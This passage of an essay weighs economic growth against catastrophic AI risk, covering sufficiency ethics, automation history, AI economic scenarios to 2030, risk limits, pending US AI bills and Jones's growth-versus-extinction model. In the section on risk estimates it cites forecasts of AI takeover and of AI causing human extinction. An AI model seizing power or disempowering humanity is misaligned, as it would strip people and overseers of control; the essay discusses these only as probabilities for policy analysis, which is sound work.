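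The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) gives the classic argument for caring about a floor. He thought it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter in itself that some had more than others. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of medicine to stay alive, but there are only 40 units. Everyone would die if the medicine were shared equally, while giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. By "enough" Frankfurt meant more than bare subsistence. A person has enough money when it is reasonable for her to be content with no more than she has, which in a rich country is well above $3 a day.

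Even critics of Frankfurt tend to accept that everyone should have enough, but they object to the claim that nothing else about distribution matters. *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (Casal 2024) shows that this claim would let one generation use up everything beyond what later people need to reach the minimum. It would also let living standards keep falling toward that minimum. If everyone had ten times the minimum and incomes fell by 1% a year, it would take about 229 years for anyone to drop below it, and a measure based only on the minimum would show nothing wrong for most of that time.

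Casal also points out that human extinction would prevent anyone in the future from being deprived. A world without people could therefore satisfy a rule that required only the absence of poverty. She would require each generation to leave enough for "enough others", so that a sufficiently large population can carry on what makes humanity valuable. This is why the definition of resource sufficiency has to include survival separately.

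It makes more sense to ask whether everyone has reliable access to the minimum than whether every single person stays above it. Casal notes that some patients can't be given enough, however much society spends on them, and prefers to speak of adequate protection. The probability that every person stays above the minimum is close to zero under any policy, so it can't usefully rank policies.

### When growth stops counting

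The floor changes what a policymaker should want. Someone who maximises long-run resources always prefers an income 7.2 times today's to one 2.7 times today's. If both put everyone safely above the floor, someone who uses resource sufficiency is indifferent between them, and the choice depends on which path is more likely to avoid catastrophe and to keep the poorest out of poverty. (A maximiser may end up nearly as indifferent if extra income eventually adds almost nothing to wellbeing.)

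In the earlier example, which uses hypothetical numbers, releasing a powerful AI system at once leads to long-run resources of 200, and releasing it in stages leads to 150. Suppose that staged release makes poverty less likely because workers have longer to adjust, and that either policy could include a guaranteed income.

| Option | Chance of survival | Chance the floor holds if civilisation survives | Resource sufficiency |
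|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Staged release | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Immediate release with guaranteed income | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| Staged release with guaranteed income | 98% | 99% | 97% |

This calculation doesn't use the 200 or the 150. Staged release with a guaranteed income is best, followed by immediate release with a guaranteed income, which is slightly ahead of staged release without one. Immediate release without a guaranteed income is far behind.

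Growth remains important wherever people are below the floor. A family living on $2 a day per person needs about 20 years to reach $3 if its income grows by 2% a year, and about 10 years at 4%. Growth above the floor also helps, because a country with savings and spare hospital beds is less likely to fall into poverty after a drought or a pandemic. But each addition to this safety margin helps less than the one before, and eventually the added safety does little to offset the harm growth causes. Casal concludes that once everyone has enough, people lose their most plausible excuse for damaging nature further.

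### What happened when machines took the work

American farming shows that jobs can fall while resources grow. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that agriculture employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 1.9% about a century later. Over that period, farms came to produce far more food, and people who no longer had to grow it could become nurses, engineers and teachers. If the government had kept 41% of workers in farming, the country would have been much poorer.

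The change took a hundred years, though, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work. A study of telephone operators gives a better idea of how automation affects people already in a job. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early 1900s. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Cities switched at different times, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used those differences to study the effect on young women's employment. Their data cover about 3,000 cities, more than 300 of which mechanised in those years, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024).

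Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Growth in clerical and service work, including some new kinds of job, made up for the loss. Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to help link individual women across censuses. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* describes how they compared operators in mechanised cities with working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, the former operators were less likely to be working, and those still working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The effects were smaller than they might have been because many women of that period left paid work anyway when they married or had children.

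Both sides can use this result. The later cohorts suggest that a local economy can absorb a large loss of jobs fairly quickly, but the operators suffered losses that growth did not make up for. The result also covers only one occupation, at a time when offices were hiring. In a related paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work completely, because switching calls was tied to almost everything else the company did and machines were profitable only in larger markets. If AI runs into similar obstacles, workers will have more time to adjust than its abilities alone would suggest.

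### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Studies of AI itself have so far relied mostly on models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, divides the US economy into tasks that people or machines can perform. It groups workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the total) and all others. The economists then make assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much faster the work gets done, how often AI replaces a worker rather than helping one, and how easily displaced workers find jobs elsewhere. They compare the outcomes under three sets of assumptions with an economy without AI.

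| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
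| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is a third higher and unemployment is about three times its normal level of 3.8%. The number of cognitive jobs falls by 21.5% in three and a half years, a loss equal to about 13% of all American workers. The yearly rate of loss is roughly ten times the rate at which workers left farming.

A government that looked only at unemployment could badly misread AI's effect on the economy. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, overall unemployment is only 3.1%, lower than without AI, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they otherwise would. If wages are very rigid, unemployment reaches 15.2%, while cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn slightly more. The technology is the same in both cases, and GDP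 is 37% higher than without AI in the first and 29% higher in the second.

In the main version of the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital unless it is redistributed. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31% and other workers together gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, would restore the cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, is optimistic in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), saying that with that much growth, governments could do things that are "unimaginable today". Korinek and colleagues are more cautious, noting that no country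 has ever made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

The gains might also be too small to share comfortably. The economists describe a case in which AI replaces many workers without making the work much more productive, and the supply of capital grows slowly. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain. Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage could be 9% lower or 30% higher than without AI, depending on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres.

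The economists attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The scenarios also leave out catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics, and they stop in 2030, so they show how fast output might grow rather than what people will have in 2080. In this kind of model, a one-time increase in research permanently raises the amount of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate, which weakens the argument from compounding. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger even in the extreme scenario, though Korinek and colleagues think this probably understates the effect, because they leave out some of the ways in which automation and research speed each other up. But if AI gives the economy a single large boost, people in 2126 will be richer by a fixed proportion, and the gap will not keep widening as it does between 1% and 2% growth.

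### Problems with a distant target

Almost anyone can claim to be helping people in 2080. A company that wants fewer safety tests can say that speed will make our grandchildren rich, and a union that wants to keep trucks under human control can say that it is preserving skills our grandchildren will need. Neither will be held accountable if its forecast is wrong. Even an honest forecast may be impossible to check. An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth a year would raise incomes by about 10% over a century, but nobody could detect it in next year's GDP figures, because statisticians often revise growth estimates by more than a tenth of a point.

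Cowen admits that economists know more about what damages growth than about what significantly increases it. He suggests that the best available idea might have a 2% chance of being right when each of its rivals has 1%. He advises holding such opinions modestly and investing in good institutions, which are likely to help in many possible futures. This is sensible, but it gives little help to an official who must soon decide whether hospitals may use an AI system for diagnosis.

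That official could ask for near-term indicators. If the developer is right about the distant benefits, something should change within two or three years, such as the number of cancers that doctors catch early or the cost of treating each patient. The permit could expire if nothing does. Changes in skills, health and natural assets can serve as indicators for a whole country, since statisticians can at least estimate them now. These indicators would expose a developer who promised early results and failed to deliver. They are much less useful when all the promised benefits come late, or when the harm is slow, such as doctors gradually losing the ability to diagnose without AI. People also learn to satisfy an indicator without improving results; a hospital, for example, can shorten its reported waiting times by starting the count later.

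Averages also hide who is poor. In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by nearly a tenth while millions of people lose their jobs or take pay cuts. A floor for the worst off helps a good deal, because wealth at the top can't make up for anyone falling below it. But if officials report only how many people are below the floor, they can improve the figure by helping those just under it and neglecting the poorest, so they should also report how far below people are.

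A floor also does nothing for a manager whose pay falls from $120,000 to $45,000, although she may lose her house. And people who stay above the floor only because a government or a few AI companies pay them are safe only while the payments continue. Some proposals, such as public wealth funds, would give them a share of the capital instead.

Finally, shadow prices are partly guesses. The value of training another accountant depends on whether firms will still want accountants in twenty years, so the same university course may look like a good investment under the modest scenario and a waste under the extreme one. The large figure for health capital depends on how economists value an extra year of life. A reasonable precaution is to calculate inclusive wealth with several sets of prices. The disagreement about prices matters for the decision only if inclusive wealth rises with some sets and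 falls with others, in which case the measure can't settle the question.

Another precaution is to keep certain stocks out of the sum and set a separate minimum for each. The economist Herman Daly, whom Casal cites, argued that nature and manufactured capital complement each other, so more of one cannot simply replace the other. The islanders' boats, for example, are worth nothing without fish, whatever price an economist assigns them. Minimum stocks would prevent boats from being counted as a replacement for lost fish, but somebody would still have to decide which stocks are irreplaceable and how much of each is enough.

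## The case for growth only within a limit on catastrophic risk

Daly's minimum stocks would stop a government from counting boats as a replacement for fish. Some philosophers would protect survival in a similar way, arguing that no amount of growth can make up for the end of civilisation. They think a government should pursue growth only through policies that keep the probability of existential catastrophe below a set limit.

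The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that extinction is far worse than other disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. If we count only deaths, the second war is only about 1% worse than the first, so Parfit's conclusion depends mostly on counting the people who would otherwise have come to exist, although the end of all art, science and family life might also matter in itself.

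### Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people. On these assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. That is a reason to move quickly, but a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it.

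A short sum reproduces this figure. Suppose that a settled future would last T years, that each year would be equally valuable, and that the future has a probability p of happening. A delay of d years then costs about p × d years of expected value, and a one-point cut in risk gains 0.01 × T. The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T / p

If the future lasts one billion years (T) and the starting chance of survival (p) is close to 1, the acceptable delay (d) is about 10 million years. A longer future or a lower starting chance of survival makes the acceptable delay longer.

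The sum needs several assumptions:

- Future lives are worth living, and their value adds up, so a life counts for no less because many other people exist.
- A good life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
- Civilisation could last for billions of years, and waiting uses up only the years of the delay.
- A catastrophe leaves nothing of value.
- Policymakers should maximise expected value, even when this means accepting a certain loss for a small change in probability.
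- The one-point cut applies to risk over all time. Preventing a catastrophe this century achieves much less if another one is likely in the next.
- The delay doesn't itself create new risks.

Bostrom says his conclusion would hold under some discounting, but not under a constant annual rate. At 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year lowers its value by about 1%, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Bostrom also accepts that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, a case he returned to in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

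### Three versions of the rule

Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, growth matters only if it affects the chance of survival or if the options are equal in that respect. Taken literally, the rule would reject an AI system that ended extreme poverty if the system raised the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion.

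*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which Maxipok goes wrong even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the world government, because the rule depends only on the chance of survival.

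The essay argues that maxipok works only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, and if nothing we do can produce one in between. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would eventually reach the best path. The essay replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care. I find this persuasive, because somebody with secure power has little need to improve.

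With a risk limit, growth and the quality of the future matter again, because they decide the choice among the options that meet the limit. In the bioweapons example, a limit of 2% would allow both options, so the policymaker could keep the freer world. With a limit of 0.5%, she would still have to accept the world government.

The remaining version keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable, a standard from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Suppose the limit is 5% and an AI system carries a 4% risk. Another week of testing would cut that to 3%. A simple limit would let the developer skip the testing, but the British standard would require it, because a week's delay is a very small loss compared with a percentage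 point of survival. Somebody still has to decide what is grossly disproportionate, so this standard also weighs growth against risk, with a strong bias towards safety.

### What a tighter limit costs

The version with a simple limit can be written as

maximise G subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ ε

G is growth in long-run resources, P(catastrophe) is the probability of existential catastrophe, and ε is the risk limit. Suppose that a regulator is deciding how long a developer must test a powerful AI system before release, and that a world without the system scores 100.

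| Testing before release | Probability of catastrophe | Long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 200 |
| 3 months | 6% | 196 |
| 6 months | 4% | 190 |
| 1 year | 2% | 176 |
| 2 years | 1% | 150 |

With a 2% limit on catastrophic risk, the regulator requires a year of testing. Loosening the limit to 4% would add 14 points of resources, or 7 for each percentage point of risk. This rate is the limit's shadow price, the growth gained by loosening it slightly. It is 26 points between limits of 1% and 2%, but 1 point between 6% and 10%. Above 10% it is zero, because every option already meets the limit.

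A high shadow price also shows that safety research is valuable. If better methods halved the risk in every row, six months of testing would be enough to meet the 2% limit. Resources would rise from 176 to 190 without anyone having to accept more risk.

The regulator also has to decide what the limit covers. If ten systems each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.6%. A limit on each system can therefore allow a large total risk, as can an annual limit over many years. A single limit on total risk avoids this, and the regulator can allocate more of the permitted risk to the systems that produce the most growth per unit of risk.

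Total risk should include dangers that AI might reduce. Suppose a country faces a 3% risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation, and an AI system would halve that risk while adding a 1% risk of its own. Total risk would fall to about 2.5%. A 0.5% limit on the risk from the AI system alone would ban it and leave total risk at 3%.

### Where the number could come from

Other dangerous industries already have numerical targets for risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. Aviation regulators generally want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member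 of the public, and regards one in a million as broadly acceptable.

None of these targets was designed for extinction risk. A reactor accident can be terrible, but people elsewhere survive and learn from it, which suggests a much stricter limit for AI. But AI might also bring far larger benefits than a reactor.

One famous limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later insisted that it had never been possible.

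A government could also refuse to let AI add more existential risk than nature does. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. Humanity has lived with that risk, but this doesn't show that doubling it is acceptable. A government might also choose a higher limit if the benefits were large enough, but it would then in effect be deciding how much benefit justifies a given amount of risk. A fixed number may still be useful, because a company with billions of dollars at stake will find it harder to argue for an exception.

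### How far estimates of AI risk differ

Most published estimates of AI risk are far above these limits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of AI researchers from late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. Spread evenly over the century, this is about one in 2,000 a year, five times the British limit for a hazard imposed on the public.

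The survey also gives reason to doubt that such answers are precise. Researchers who were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from a failure to control AI, with no deadline, gave a median of 10%. Those asked how likely it was to result from any advance in AI gave a median of 5%, even though this broader question includes every case covered by the narrower one.

Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. That statement includes no number, so a regulator could not compare it directly with a limit. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly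 damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A regulator who used his estimates would first have to choose which of these events the limit covers.

Skilled forecasters have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with outstanding records gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave a median of 3%. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

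A limit on catastrophic risk does little to resolve disagreement about when to release a system if risk estimates differ a hundredfold. Suppose one adviser accepts the risks in the table above and another thinks each of them is a hundred times too high. With a limit of 1%, the first adviser recommends two years of testing and the second recommends immediate release, which she thinks carries a risk of only 0.1%. The regulator would have to lower the limit to 0.01% to make the second adviser recommend two years of testing, but the first adviser would then reject every option.

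The regulator could weight each adviser's estimate by how likely that adviser is to be right. If both are equally likely, the risk of immediate release is the average of 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%. Even if the pessimist has only a 10% chance of being right, the combined risk is 1.09%, still above the limit. A small chance that the pessimists are right can therefore rule out an option, though the regulator still has to estimate that chance.

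### Limits in the US bills of late 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

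The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a risk limit, since it would let the Commerce Secretary block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, whatever its benefits. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. Both are easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues criticise the bill because most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

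The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an earlier version of the bill, could block models without setting a fixed limit on risk. It treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, so a high-risk model could pass if its benefits were high enough. The text also defines catastrophe much more broadly than philosophers do, including any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A probability that would be intolerable for extinction might be reasonable for an incident of that size, so a regulator would need separate limits for the two.

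The burden of proof matters too, especially when experts disagree so widely. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a model stays off the market until it is approved. If nobody can show whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, the model is likely to stay in use under the July text but remain unreleased under licensing.

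The federal government already has a form of licensing. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much risk the government accepts.

Congress also has to decide whether states may be stricter. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A state could then set a lower risk limit than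 the federal one, although a catastrophe caused by a model released elsewhere could still reach it.

### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a civilisation which avoids one catastrophe has a very long future ahead of it. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that if existential risk stays high, reducing it this century is worth far less than Bostrom suggests, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon.

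Thorstad starts with a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r

If each century is worth v and the risk per century is r, surviving the present century is worth v/r. This includes the century itself plus the expected value of everything after it, which is 4v at a risk of 20% per century and 999v at 0.1%. When the risk is 20%, survival is worth 5v, and halving this century's risk to 10% gains a tenth of that, or 0.5v. When the risk is 2%, survival is worth 50v, and halving this century's risk gains 1% of that, which is again 0.5v.

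Removing a single percentage point of risk is worth less when the background risk is higher. It is worth 50 years of human life at a background risk of 2%, but only five years at 20%. Bostrom put the value at over 10 million years.

More optimistic assumptions help less than one might expect when risk is high. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, the tenth century, counting this one as the first, is worth 100 times as much as this one. Under that assumption, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%. Lasting reductions don't fully solve the problem either. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper points out that halving a 20% risk in every future century would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

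The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk later fell. The table gives the results in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
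|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Bostrom's figure requires the later risk to be even lower, about one in ten million per century, for civilisation to last a billion years on average.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. New technologies created much of today's danger, and future ones will probably be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad notes that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting the world would give such a country's government at most twenty times as many people to protect, which is far from enough to make the risk negligible. Some economists expect richer societies to spend more on safety, though Thorstad questions whether the spending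 would work.

He leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period because, he says, it raises too many questions for one paper. One commenter on Harris's summary considers this a serious omission, since AI seems to be the main reason most people believe the danger is temporary. Another thinks it is wishful thinking to expect AI to keep all risks near zero forever. Wei Dai replies that a technologically mature civilisation could defend itself against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. Nobody has evidence about such a civilisation, so the value of survival in Bostrom's sum remains very uncertain.

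Thorstad's objection is most damaging to the rule that survival always takes priority, which holds only if the future is valuable enough to outweigh everything else. The case for a risk limit requires a much weaker assumption. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, even if civilisation had no long future to protect.

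## The case for trading growth against extinction risk at a price

Saving 80 million lives in expectation is an enormous but finite benefit, so it makes sense to ask how much growth is worth giving up for it. People who accept the fourth rule answer by putting a price on each percentage point of extinction risk.

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, usually based on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept another $1,000 a year for a job that kills, on average, one of them a year. Together they accept $10 million for one expected death, although none of them would sell their life for that sum. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about that much or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

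Under a 2% limit on extinction risk, a regulator must reject an AI system with a 2.1% risk even if it would cure most cancers, yet may accept one with a 1.9% risk that makes office software slightly cheaper. Putting a price on the risk would let the regulator weigh it against the value of the cancer cure.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones derives a price for extinction risk from a simple model. Each year that people run a powerful AI, it raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner chooses the number of years, T, for society as a whole. If c₀ is consumption today, people who survive will consume c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever.

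Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. The planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T. Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times what people would lose. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of an extra unit. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain, which happens when

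v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. To estimate it for the United States, Jones assumes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live and a statistical life worth $10 million. Each remaining year is then worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

At today's incomes, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption forever. An AI with a 1% annual extinction risk is worth running if it adds 10% a year to consumption, but not if it adds 5%.

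The price rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast it rises depends on gamma (γ), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. In the table, c is a multiple of today's American average.

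| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, ln c has to reach 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. A planner with this γ would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a gain much larger than the roughly 18-fold growth in American output per person since 1870. When γ is 2, 7c has to reach 11, so consumption only has to rise by 57%, and the planner would stop after about four and a half years.

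If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. Since v is already 6, the planner never runs the AI, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is an annual risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the risk from a future AI precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that.

A γ of 1 also has the strange consequence that making the AI safer can raise the total risk the planner accepts. If engineers halved the annual risk to 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. With a γ of 2, the planner following the formula would never accept a total risk above about 5%, however low the annual risk is.

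### Why even unlimited wealth is worth little

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. With a γ of 2, a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 in Jones's figures and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, so AI can't make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now, however rich it makes people. With a γ of 1 there is no limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a γ above 1.

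His second model uses this ceiling and treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies an average life of 100 years. The planner also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. When γ is 2, the value of the future is

7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the discount rate plus the death rate. Without AI, r and g are both 2%, so the value is 350 − 25 = 325. The planner should adopt the AI if the chance of survival times the value of the future with AI is more than 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus 325 divided by that value.

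| If the AI does not kill everyone | Value of the future | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 10% a year | 342 | 4.9% |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Consumption grows by 10% a year and the death rate halves | 458 | 29% |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once and the death rate halves | 467 | 30% |

The acceptable risk is only about two percentage points higher for infinite consumption than for 10% growth, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. With a γ of 3, the acceptable risks fall to 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for infinite consumption. With a γ just above 1, they are 35% and 93%.

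Most of the disagreement about γ is over a narrower range. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10% for fast growth, twice the figure for a γ of 2. But the evidence on γ comes from choices such as how much to save or insure, and it may be a poor guide to how people would value becoming fifty times richer.

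### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of that comes from longer lives, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%. Another dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, but another year of life is worth at least as much as the last one. Jones writes that preventing deaths from cancer and causing deaths through extinction are "in the same units". In his simple model, someone facing a 1% annual risk from disease and a 1% annual risk from AI has the same chance of survival as someone facing a 2% annual risk from disease alone.

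Jones chose a very large improvement, since halving the death rate in his model raises the average life from 100 years to 200. Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth while raising growth to 10%, the acceptable risk would be almost 10%, about double what growth alone would justify. Anyone who uses this argument for a particular AI system needs evidence that it will help people live longer, because a system that only makes offices more productive is still subject to the 4.9% limit.

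Jones finds that when AI doesn't lengthen lives, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious. When he lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%, the extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If deaths and discounting together came to zero, the planner would accept no risk, because that would mean staking an infinitely valuable future on a finite gain. Bostrom's argument about delay follows a similar logic.

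If AI also halves the death rate, however, lower discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives enormous weight to the additional people. Jones also considers a world where the same number of people are born every year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population only once. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would still accept up to a 50% risk there.

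harsimony finds it odd to assume that AI could double the human lifespan but not affect the birth rate. If AI can make the population grow faster, the acceptable risk approaches certainty, and a society that kept making such choices would destroy itself. With population growth rising from 1% to 2% a year, harsimony's version of the model accepts a 52% risk. That falls to 36% if the value of extra people rises only with the logarithm of the population, and to 8% if it levels off faster. The choice between those assumptions is about ethics, so better forecasts of what AI can do would not settle it.

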